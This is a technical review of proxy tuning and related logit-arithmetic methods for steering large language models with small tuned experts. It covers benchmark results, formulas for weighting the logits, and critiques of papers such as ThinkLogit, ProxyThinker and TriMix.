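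Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra pretraining being general, but size does matter for code when the large model itself is trained on code. On CodexEval, the directly tuned models scored 68.9% at 7 billion parameters, 78.6% at 13 billion and 89.2% at 70 billion. The difference between two general models doesn't help because neither has had that training. It reflects how much better a larger model predicts ordinary text, but not what a larger model would have learned from the code.

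On TriviaQA, by contrast, proxy tuning nearly matched direct tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model. An answer counted only if it exactly matched one of the accepted ones, so the expert could help a great deal just by steering answers into the right format, while the facts came from the large model. With the arithmetic expert, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on GSM, slightly above the 51.8% of Meta's chat model of the same size, which had received general instruction tuning. A small expert tuned for one task can therefore improve results on that task more than broad tuning of the large model does.

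### Factuality and helpfulness

Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning to separate the gains of pretraining at a larger scale from those of tuning at a larger scale. They compared four arrangements: a small tuned model, a large tuned model, a large untuned model plus a small pair's shift ("up-scaling", which is proxy tuning) and a small untuned model plus a large pair's shift ("down-scaling"). Down-scaling is needed for the comparison but otherwise has little practical use, since anyone who can run it already has the large tuned model.

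Mitchell and colleagues did this with Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, another family of open models. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large ones mostly had between 65 and 180 billion. Each arrangement answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers used GPT-4 to count the factual errors in each answer and to estimate the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it, which was their measure of helpfulness. They then scaled the results so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned one scored 1.

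Up-scaling, which increases the scale of pretraining, produced nearly 70% of the gain in factuality and a smaller gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling, which increases the scale of tuning, mostly improved helpfulness. The factuality gain is measured from the small expert, so it is more impressive than a similar figure for gap closed would be.

This agrees with the token analysis, which showed that proxy tuning mainly changes the untuned large model's reasoning and style. Mitchell and colleagues compared proxy tuning with the small expert instead and found large changes at only a few positions, including a digit in a calorie count in one sample answer.

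The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4's judgments. To check them, Mitchell and colleagues had people look for factual errors in 100 answers from a model that made errors in about half of its answers. The annotators and GPT-4 agreed on whether an answer contained an error only 61% of the time, when random guessing would give about 50%. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them, so they consider it more accurate than hurried annotators. This supports the factuality scores, although the sample is small and the people settling the disagreements had designed the method. The check did not cover helpfulness, where a judge could more easily mistake a pleasant style for substance.

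The expert and the large model need not come from the same family. Hayase and colleagues, working with bytes instead of tokens, steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The combination outperformed both the untuned large model and the expert.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write solutions that can run to thousands of tokens, checking their steps, finding mistakes and trying other approaches. Steering a model to do this is a harder test than instruction tuning, because the model has to sustain a long argument. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) applied the standard formula to this problem in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* and called the method ThinkLogit.

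The large model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The expert, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was 21 times smaller and had learned long reasoning from 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training served as the comparison for direct tuning. The benchmarks included problems from the American mathematics competitions AIME and AMC, the hardest level of the MATH problem set, doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Scores are averages over eight attempts per problem.

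| Benchmark (scores in %) | Untuned 32B | 1.5B expert | ThinkLogit | Directly tuned 32B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21% |
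| Average | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 | 30% |

ThinkLogit beat both the untuned model and the expert on all six benchmarks, though it beat the expert by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025. It even helped on science and programming, where the expert was much weaker than the model it steered. But it closed only 30% of the gap, far less than in the instruction-tuning experiments. When compared with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model tuned on just 1,000 reasoning examples, it closed 45%.

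Longer solutions alone don't explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues lengthened a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions by inserting "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish. On AMC, solutions grew to about 8,000 tokens, from about 800 for the untuned model, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. ThinkLogit's solutions averaged 4,300 tokens and were correct 62% of the time.

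Steering from the first token tended to cause repetition, so the large model wrote 100 tokens before the shift was added. Without this delay, accuracy on AMC was 51%, lower than with no steering. For instruction tuning, proxy tuning changed the first tokens most, so the best place to start steering seems to depend on what the expert has learned.

Zhang and colleagues also tried tuning the 32-billion-parameter model directly on 10,000 correct solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter expert, instead of using the expert's logits. The tuned model's score on AIME 2025 stayed at 8.3%, compared with 19.2% for ThinkLogit. They present this as a failure, but on AMC the tuned model scored 61.6%, almost level with ThinkLogit's 62.2%, and used about a quarter of the tokens.

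Steered models can also imitate careful checking without benefiting from it. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever removes the last token wins. The model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but it still included 21 in its list of losing positions. This mistake hid the pattern that solves the problem, which is that a player loses when facing a multiple of five tokens, or two more than a multiple of five. The model then went back to working through piles one at a time, which is impractical for piles of up to 2,024 tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing the shift when the text starts to repeat itself.

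Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter expert with a 7-billion one raised accuracy from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on AMC, closing about two thirds of the gap on each. The comparison leaves out the 7-billion expert's own scores, so it doesn't show whether the 32-billion model outperformed that expert.

### Retraining the expert to suit the large model

The expert learned from long solutions, but the large model normally writes short ones, so the logit shift may not suit the large model's text. In a version called ThinkLogit-DPO, Zhang and colleagues retrain the expert to account for the large model's strengths and weaknesses.

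1. The large model and the expert each attempt problems from the harder levels of the MATH training set five times.
2. A program checks the final answers and pairs a correct solution from one model with an incorrect solution to the same problem from the other. This gave about 12,000 pairs in which the large model was right and 43,000 in which the expert was right.
3. The expert trains on 10,000 of these pairs, chosen at random, by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

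DPO adjusts the expert to maximise the average of

ln σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here r is the implicit reward, now calculated with the original expert as the reference model. If both solutions have the same reward, σ is 0.5, and if the correct one's reward is higher by 2, σ is 0.88. Training therefore makes the correct solution more probable relative to the incorrect one than it was under the original expert. Pairs in which the large model's solution is correct train the expert to preserve what the large model already does well, and pairs in which the expert's solution is correct train it to correct the large model's errors more strongly. The anti-expert doesn't change, so the new shift equals the old one plus whatever retraining changed in the expert.

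The benefit was small, with the average over the six benchmarks rising from 42.5% to 43.5%. Scores on level 5 MATH problems improved most, from 55.3% to 58.5%, while programming scores fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. All the training pairs came from mathematics, which Zhang and colleagues think is why programming did not benefit.

Retraining can easily do harm. On AMC, steering with the original expert gave 62.2% and the full recipe 63.7%, but every simpler recipe scored lower than no retraining:

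| How Zhang and colleagues retrained the expert | AMC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, both kinds of mixed pair | 63.7 |
| No retraining | 62.2 |
| Imitating correct solutions from R1 | 60.9 |
| DPO, the expert's own correct and incorrect solutions | 58.8 |
| DPO, only pairs in which the expert was right | 57.2 |
| Imitating the expert's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| DPO, only pairs in which the large model was right | 51.9 |
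| Imitating the large model's correct solutions | 44.7 |

Training the expert to imitate the large model was the worst choice, presumably because the expert learned to write short solutions and lost the behaviour that the shift was meant to transfer. Some of these recipes made the expert better at solving problems by itself, so a stronger expert does not guarantee a more useful shift.

### Models that read images

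*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) extended the method to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. All three models receive the same image. The experiments added only half the shift, using a shift weight α of 0.5.

In a small experiment on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer, Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of a 2-billion-parameter model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then used each as an expert to steer a 7-billion-parameter model. The imitation-trained expert scored higher on its own, at 61.0% against 58.4%. But steering with it left the larger model at 62.5%, slightly below its unsteered 62.7%, while steering with the expert trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 66.3%. Training the larger model directly by imitation only raised its score to 63.4%, so the imitation-trained expert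 may have failed to help because this kind of training does little for a model of that size.

For larger models, the closest comparison uses VL-Rethinker, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter version served as the expert, and its 32- and 72-billion versions showed the effect of training a large model directly. The large models being steered were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison tested whether the logit shift could add reasoning. The benchmarks were MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision, which test mathematics with figures; R1-Onevision-Bench, which covers several subjects; and MMMU, which requires much specialist knowledge.

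| Benchmark (scores in %) | 32B: unsteered | steered | directly trained | 72B: unsteered | steered | directly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| MMMU | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

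On the three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed between 38% and 83% of the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model and between 24% and 60% for the 72-billion-parameter one. The percentage means little where direct training changed the score by only a point or two, as on R1-Onevision-Bench, where steering closed 221% of the 32-billion model's gap. Neither steering nor direct training made any real difference on MMMU. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that learning to reason at length helps little when the difficulty is a lack of knowledge.

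The most striking result came from a different expert, OpenVLThinker-7B, which scored only 25.3% on MathVision by itself. Its shift raised the 32-billion model from 38.4% to 40.8%, just above the directly trained model. The expert plainly wasn't supplying answers, which supports the idea that it passed on a way of working. But the same expert lowered the 72-billion model's score from 38.1% to 36.2%, so the gain may be partly luck.

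Results differ on whether a steered model keeps its advantage when it can make many attempts at each problem. With Xiao and colleagues' method, the steered model did better on a single attempt, but the unsteered model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Zhang and colleagues found that the steered model's lead on AIME 2025 widened up to 16 attempts.

### Distance in size and difficulty of the task

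Ouyang and colleagues show most clearly how results depend on the expert's size, because they steered the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with three pairs of small models. The percentages below are calculated from their accuracy scores.

| Gap closed for the 32B model | 1.5B pair | 7B pair | 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 33% | 87% | 105% |
| MATH500 | 40% | 82% | 95% |
| OlympiadBench | 31% | 73% | 88% |
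| GSM | 8% | 50% | 85% |
| AMC 2023 | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| AIME 2024 | 38% | 54% | 62% |
| Average | 27% | 63% | 85% |

Larger pairs did better on every benchmark. The 1.5-billion-parameter results probably understate what a pair of that size can do, since its expert was trained with a different prompt from the one used in the test. The low GSM figures are also less meaningful than they look, because the untuned model already solved 93% of the problems and direct tuning added under three points. The 14-billion-parameter pair fell furthest short of direct tuning on AIME, the hardest of the six benchmarks, where it raised the large model's score from 3.3% to 18.3%, while direct tuning reached 27.6%.

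In the Llama 2 experiments, a 7-billion-parameter pair steered large models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Moving to the larger model lowered the share of the gap closed from 77% to 53% on GSM with the chat expert, and from 71% to 32% on CodexEval with the code expert. The share stayed above 95% on AlpacaFarm and rose from 84% to 98% on TriviaQA. The difference in size mattered most for mathematics and code, where the directly tuned large models had learned to solve problems that their small counterparts could not, and little where tuning had taught the small model how to respond and the large model already had the knowledge.

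## Why is the large model's weight usually fixed at one?

Three models' logits can be added in many proportions, and proxy tuning is only one of them. The general formula is

softmax(a × z + b × z⁺ + c × z⁻)

where a, b and c are the weights on the logits of the large model, the expert and the anti-expert. Since adding logits multiplies probabilities, each weight acts as a power. For every token, the formula multiplies pᵃ, (p⁺)ᵇ and (p⁻)ᶜ, then rescales the results. Standard proxy tuning has weights of 1, 1 and −1. With a shift weight α they become 1, α and −α, so α = 0 gives the large model alone.

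Two related methods use the same weighted sum of logits. Contrastive decoding subtracts a small untuned model's logits from a large model's, so the weights are 1 for the large model, 0 for a small tuned model and −1 for the small untuned one. The DExperts variant without an expert uses the pretrained model in the expert's place, which makes the weights 1 + α, 0 and −α. Liu, Sap and colleagues used α = 2 in their toxicity experiments, so the pretrained model's weight was 3.

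### What the total controls

The weights in proxy tuning add up to one, whatever the value of α. Suppose all three models give the same logits at some position. The weighted sum is then (a + b + c) times those logits, so a total of one leaves them unchanged. A total of two would double them and make the distribution sharper, as happened when adding two models' logits raised the probability of "true" to 0.92. A total of zero would give every token the same probability, which is why contrastive decoding has trouble with "unicorn".

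Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number multiplies every summed logit by that number, which is equivalent to changing the temperature. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding picks the same token.

For greedy decoding, then, only the ratios between the weights matter, so fixing the large model's weight at one just sets the scale. It does restrict the ratios when the weights must also add up to one, because the two conditions force c to equal −b and leave α as the only free number. For example, weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.5 add up to one, but rescaling them to give the large model a weight of one produces 1, 2 and −1, which no value of α can match.

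The three-token example shows these effects. The large model's logits were 2, 1 and 0, and the shift was −0.5, 2 and 0.

| Weights a, b, c | Total | Summed logits | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (large model alone) | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5, 24.5, 9.0 |
| 1, 0.4, −0.4 | 1 | 1.8, 1.8, 0 | 46.2, 46.2, 7.6 |
| 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 1.75, 2, 0 | 40.7, 52.2, 7.1 |
| 1, 1, −1 (standard proxy tuning) | 1 | 1.5, 3, 0 | 17.5, 78.6, 3.9 |
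| 1, 2, −2 | 1 | 1, 5, 0 | 1.8, 97.6, 0.7 |
| 2, 2, −2 | 2 | 3, 6, 0 | 4.7, 95.0, 0.2 |
| 1, 0, −1 (contrastive decoding) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 38.4, 38.4, 23.3 |

The first two tokens are tied when 2 − 0.5α = 1 + 2α, or α = 0.4. Above that, greedy decoding always picks the second token, so α = 0.5 and α = 1 give the same result. Sampling is more sensitive to α, since the second token's probability is 52% at α = 0.5 and 79% at α = 1.

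### Two meanings of "dominant"

*Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticises proxy tuning for a "large-model-dominant assumption", though the large model is dominant only in one sense.

In standard proxy tuning, the expert has exactly the same weight as the large model. Swapping the two would not change the sum, as a third way of grouping it makes plain:

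z⁻ + (z − z⁻) + (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here the formula starts from the small untuned model and adds two changes, one from larger scale and one from tuning, each with a weight of one. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because whichever model differs more from the small untuned one affects the result more.

The large model is dominant in the sense that it is the anchor, so when the shift is zero, the output is the large model's distribution. Lowering α toward zero brings the output closer to that distribution, but generally no value of α gives the small expert's distribution. That would require a formula anchored on the expert, with weights of γ on the large model, 1 on the expert and −γ on the untuned small model. Here γ sets how much of the difference between the large and untuned small models' logits to add. The two formulas are the same only when α and γ are both 1.

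*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) describes a method closer to the second version. While tuning the small model, the method adds the difference between a larger model's logits and the untuned small model's, with a weight of 0.8 on every dataset. According to the paper, too high a weight would make the small model rely on the large one instead of learning from the tuning data, and pass on the large model's noise.

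To judge when equal weights are reasonable, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how much two Qwen2.5 models differed from the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used the first token of each answer on HumanEval, the programming test called CodexEval above. The KL divergence was 0.140 for a 3-billion instruction-tuned model and 0.142 for a 1.5-billion model trained further on code. They conclude that equal weights suit programming and that this explains proxy tuning's success there. But that success was limited, since the small code expert usually did better alone than combined with a larger Llama 2 model. Similar divergences may keep one model from dominating the other, but they don't show that the large model contributes anything useful.

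### The case for the default

The theory of tuning as reward maximisation gives the large model a weight of one because changing the reward or the penalty changes only the factor that multiplies the reference model's probability. The probability is always raised to the power of one. Giving the large model a weight of 0.5 would amount to tuning a flattened version of it, one that is less confident in everything it learned in pretraining.

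Hayase and colleagues present the same idea as an identity:

tuned logits = untuned logits + (tuned logits − untuned logits)

Proxy tuning replaces only the term in brackets, estimating it from the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' logits. If that estimate were perfect, the right value of α would be 1. In DExperts, α = 1 had no such meaning because there was no directly tuned model to match.

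Another reason is that people usually run the large model for its knowledge, as the factuality results of Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Lowering its weight would weaken its correct preferences along with its mistakes.

Fixing the weights also saves work. Choosing them by experiment requires examples with known answers, and people who use proxy tuning may have few of those. Liu and colleagues left α out of their main experiments for simplicity, and Mitchell and colleagues list having no extra settings as one of the method's advantages. The search grows quickly when both weights are free. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried 49 pairs of weights on each of 28 tasks, and the size of the search limited them to a single combination of model sizes. Automatic methods can choose weights without such a search, but they rely on their own assumptions.

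This reasoning assumes that the large model is competent in the domain. The sum gives the large model's wrong preferences the same weight as its right ones. Suppose the large model favours a wrong token over the right one by 3 logits, the small untuned model has no preference, and the tuned expert favours the right token by 2. The expert alone would answer correctly, but the combination favours the wrong token by 1. This is a serious problem in languages that the large model barely learned in pretraining, where it can be weaker than the small expert.

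### Varying the strength of the shift

Liu and colleagues tested the default by varying α from 0.2 to 2.0 on the open-ended questions of TruthfulQA. The share of true answers kept rising with α, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that some instruction tuning helps a model address the question, but too much makes it more likely to decline to answer.

The default α of 1 is therefore a compromise on this test, and the best value depends on how much a user minds unhelpful answers. The rise in truthfulness is also less impressive than it looks, because the test counts declining to answer as truthful.

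Xiao and colleagues ran a finer test on models that read images. They steered the 32-billion-parameter model with two different experts, raising α from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Values from 0.1 to 1.0 generally improved on the unsteered model. With VL-Rethinker-7B as the expert, the best value beat their usual α of 0.5 on both mathematics benchmarks:

| Accuracy (%) | Unsteered 32B | α = 0.5 | Best α | Directly trained 32B | 7B expert alone |
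|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 32.3 |
| MathVerse | 53.8 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 54.2 |

These best values of α were chosen on the same benchmarks that supply the scores, so the scores probably overstate the accuracy someone would get by choosing α in advance. The range of useful values is more informative because it suggests that a rough guess is often good enough. As α approached 1.5, accuracy moved towards the small expert's, and on MathVision it fell below the unsteered model's.

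Attributes such as sentiment have no correct strength, so larger values of α can make sense. In another DExperts experiment, Liu, Sap and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. A positive α made the text more positive, and a negative α reversed the roles of expert and anti-expert. On prompts that GPT-2 Large continued positively half the time, 94% of continuations were positive with α = 3.2 and only 4% with α = −3.2. Perplexity rose from 29 to 46 in both cases. The team stopped at 3.2 because beyond that point, further gains in sentiment came with larger losses in fluency.

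Even α = 3.2 made only 36% of continuations positive on prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. In a preliminary test of rewriting, α = −4 turned a sentence about cats playing with yarn into one about cats playing with "rotten cereal", which was more negative but no longer described the same scene.

### Blending two shifts

The formula can also hold more than one expert. Developers often want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflict when, for example, someone asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Direct tuning settles the balance during training. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to adjust it afterwards, so they tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one on examples of helpfulness and the other on examples of harmlessness. They then added a blend of the two shifts:

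z + λ(z_help − z⁻) + (1 − λ)(z_safe − z⁻)

Here z_help and z_safe are the two experts' logits. The formula adds only the helpfulness shift when λ = 1, only the harmlessness shift when λ = 0, and a mixture of the two for values in between. When the formula is multiplied out, the large model has a weight of 1, the helpfulness expert λ, the harmlessness expert 1 − λ, and the anti-expert −1. The weights still sum to one, and the shifts are still added to the large model's logits.

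GPT-4 judged how helpful the responses were and what share were harmful. Changing λ smoothly shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Responses were more helpful at any given level of harm when the large model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead of the 7-billion one. Neither the large model nor the experts needed retraining for each new balance.

This kind of blending is interpolation. The experts' weights are never negative and add up to one, so each token's combined shift lies between the two experts' shifts. An α above 1 is extrapolation, because it shifts the large model's logits further than tuning shifted the small model's.

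### Why a larger α is not simply more tuning

In theory, a larger α corresponds to stronger tuning. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model combined with its own untuned version. If the model was tuned with a penalty of strength β, multiplying the shift by α gives the whole-response distribution that tuning with a penalty of β/α would have given. Here the untuned model is both the large model and the anti-expert, so its weights add up to 1 − α, and the tuned model's weight is α.

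They tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. They tuned Google's T5-Large at one penalty strength, then scaled the shift by factors from 0.5 to 10. For comparison, they also retrained the model at the penalty corresponding to each factor. Another Google model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The scaled and retrained models performed similarly, even at factors of 2, 5 and 10. Some factors above 1 produced better summaries than the original tuning, evidently because the original penalty had been too strong.

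*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on this by training a model to reproduce the combined distribution at a chosen strength, so that two models don't have to run for every token.

But a weak penalty can also cause problems, because it allows a model's reward to increase at the expense of everything else. Liu, Guo and colleagues rewarded a small summarising model for keeping within a certain length, and the overall quality of its summaries fell as this reward rose. In another test, PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments about student debt as natural prose without adding anything. With α near zero it invented claims, and with α = 2 it kept to the arguments it was given. With α = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

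In proxy tuning, the small pair's shift only partly matches what direct tuning would do to the large model, so a larger α also magnifies the mismatch. These experiments avoided this further difficulty.

The mismatch can be especially harmful for rare tokens. Suppose the large model gives a sensible token a probability of 60% and a nonsense token 0.01%. The expert gives the sensible token twice the probability that the anti-expert does. Both small models give the nonsense token tiny, poorly estimated probabilities, and the expert's happens to be 100 times the anti-expert's.

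| α | Odds of the sensible token against the nonsense token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 120 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 21 |

The large model gives the nonsense token a low probability, which still keeps it out of the output at α = 1, but at α = 3 a chance error in the small models' estimates outweighs it. Removing the large model's least likely tokens beforehand, as DExperts does, would prevent this failure.

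As α grows without limit, all the probability goes to the token with the largest shift, which may have a low probability under the expert. The output therefore does not approach the expert's distribution, although Xiao and colleagues place the expert's score at infinity on their graph. At finite α, a token's probability rises with α only while its shift is above the average shift, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. This average rises as probability moves towards tokens with larger shifts, so a good token with a fairly large shift can gain probability at first and lose it later.

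*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds a similar pattern in activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by α, to a model's internal state. In the paper's simplified model, the logits also change in proportion to α. The paper describes a "sweet spot" where the desired tokens are likely but the distribution has not yet collapsed onto a few of them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw a severe collapse when they steered a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice reading questions in Kazakh, using a 1.5-billion-parameter expert trained on Kazakh text. Accuracy was 54% with α = 1, 13% with α = 5 and 6% with α = 10. A score of 6% is so low that the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. The imbalance seems to have mattered more than the size of the weights, since accuracy was 48% with weights of 5, 5 and −9.

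A short calculation shows when a larger α should help. Let s be the change that direct tuning would make to the large model's logits, and d the small pair's shift. The value of α that brings αd closest to s, measured by the sum of squared differences over the vocabulary, is

α = cosine similarity of s and d × (length of s / length of d)

The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the two shifts are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the best α is 0.7. The best α is above 1 only when the small pair's shift is so weak that scaling it up helps despite its imperfect direction. Closeness in logits does not guarantee good answers, but the calculation gives a reason to expect the best α to be below 1 unless the shift is clearly too weak.

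Ouyang and colleagues compared the directions of the shifts but not their lengths, so their measurements can't show whether α should be above or below 1. A safer way to get better results is to improve the shift itself, for example by using a larger expert, as Zhang and colleagues did.

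## When should the small tuned model outweigh the large one?

Equal weights work well when each model is good at something the other lacks, but less well when the large model is poor at what the small one has learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied this problem in languages with so little written text that large models barely know them, mainly four languages of China (Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian). A research group can often afford to train a small model on the available text, but not a large one, and it rarely has examples of instructions with good responses in the language. Their method, TriMix, doesn't require training the large model on the language or having such examples.

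The expert in TriMix is a small model further pretrained on raw text in the target language, so it has learned the language but not how to follow instructions. The anti-expert is the same model before that extra training. The large model is an off-the-shelf model that was instruction-tuned in languages such as English.

Standard proxy tuning failed badly when it was applied to Llama 2 to write a title for a Uyghur news story about the footballer Lionel Messi. It produced the Uyghur for "Messi didn't rest last week" followed by bytes that do not form any characters. With the same three models, TriMix produced a readable title about Messi's apology to his club. Tokenizers built mostly for English split rare scripts into very small pieces, so a single wrong token can probably ruin a character.

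### Three vectors and three weights

TriMix starts from the logits of the small untuned model and adds three differences, which the paper calls vectors. Here z denotes the logits of the large instruction-tuned model, z₀ those of the same model before instruction tuning, z⁺ those of the expert and z⁻ those of the anti-expert.

- Task skill is z − z₀, the change that instruction tuning made to the large model.
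- Language skill is z⁺ − z⁻, the familiar shift.
- Scale is z₀ − z⁻, the difference between a large and a small untuned model.

With a coefficient on each vector, the sum is

z⁻ + t(z − z₀) + b(z⁺ − z⁻) + s(z₀ − z⁻)

This would require running four models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoid that by giving task skill and scale the same coefficient, a. The two terms then add up to a(z − z₀ + z₀ − z⁻), the large untuned model cancels, and the rest is

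a × z + b × z⁺ + (1 − a − b) × z⁻

The weight c is 1 − a − b, so the weights always add up to one. (The paper writes α for a and β for b, so its α is not the shift weight.) Standard proxy tuning is the case a = 1, b = 1. With the shortcut, increasing the benefit of scale also increases the effect of instruction tuning. The paper leaves separate coefficients to future work.

Letting the large model's weight, a, vary can change which token wins. In the earlier example, the large model scored a wrong token 3 logits above the right one, the expert scored the right one 2 logits higher, and the anti-expert scored them equally, so proxy tuning chose the wrong token. With a = 0.33 and b = 0.74, the right token leads by 0.74 × 2 − 0.33 × 3, or about 0.5. It wins here whenever b is more than 1.5 times a.

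### Choosing weights without labelled examples

TriMix offers two rules for choosing the weights a and b without correct answers, which is useful when there are too few labelled examples to compare many weights by accuracy. Each rule tries 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for both weights, which makes 36 pairs.

One rule picks the pair with the lowest perplexity on the prompt, which contains up to five worked examples and the new input. For a prompt of n tokens,

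perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the weighted sum gives to each token that actually appears. If three tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If another pair of weights gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, it is about 2.5, and the rule prefers that pair.

The other rule picks the pair with the lowest entropy for the first token of the response. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

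H = −Σᵢ P(i) ln P(i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For four answer options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.94 nats, and for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 1.28 nats. A rule that minimises entropy would choose the weights that produce the more confident distribution, whether or not the most probable option is correct.

In the experiments, each rule used 50 examples from a task to set one pair of weights for the whole task. (Other methods choose weights afresh for each input or token.)

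The perplexity rule had the better average in every comparison. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses the entire prompt, while the entropy rule uses a single prediction. It seems at least as important that perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, much of it in the language concerned. A model that predicts the language poorly therefore scores badly on perplexity, but it still scores well on entropy if it is confidently wrong, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct.

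Judging a model by its perplexity on the prompt comes from earlier work on combining models. Mavromatis, Karypis and Karypis (2024) reason in *Pack of LLMs* that low perplexity suggests a text resembles what the model saw in pretraining. Over 25 tasks, weights based on perplexity beat both an equal blend and the single best-matched model by nearly two percentage points. These weights all lie between 0 and 1, so no model is subtracted.

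But perplexity on the prompt measures how well a model predicts the question, not whether it can answer it. It also doesn't help choose between models that predict the prompt about equally well. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) adapted this method to combine copies of one model that had each done different reasoning beforehand. With two copies, the perplexities were so close that one copy got an average weight of 0.49, and the combination failed. Giving all the weight to one copy also failed, so better weights alone would not have fixed the problem.

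### Results against proxy tuning and single models

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested TriMix on MiLiC-Eval, which has seven tasks in four languages spoken in China. Topic classification, reply selection and reading comprehension are multiple choice. Translation into English and mathematics problems require an answer in English, while translation from English and giving a text a title require writing in the language itself. For Llama 2, they left out Kazakh and added topic classification and reading comprehension in Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Bengali. The scores below are averages over languages and tasks, and combine accuracy with measures of how much a text overlaps with a reference.

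| Expert + large model | Expert alone | Large model alone | Proxy tuning | TriMix, entropy | TriMix, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B + 3B | 30.7 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 27.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B + 7B | 30.7 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B + 14B | 30.7 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| Llama 2, 7B + 13B | 33.6 | 23.2 | 31.3 | – | 38.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B + 12B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 44.3 | – | 48.0 |

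(The paper's summary gives proxy tuning 28.5 with the 3B model, but its scores for the individual tasks work out to 27.5.)

Proxy tuning did worse than the better of its two components in all five rows. TriMix with the perplexity rule beat both components in every row, by 0.4 to 5.1 points. With a pair of Llama 3.2 models, it scored 27.4, compared with 25.2 for the best single model. The smallest gain could easily be chance, since the researchers ran each setting only once. Merging the parameters of the 1.5B expert with those of a 1.5B instruction-tuned model scored 30.9, nearly matching TriMix's 31.1, and a merged model takes no more compute to run than a single small one.

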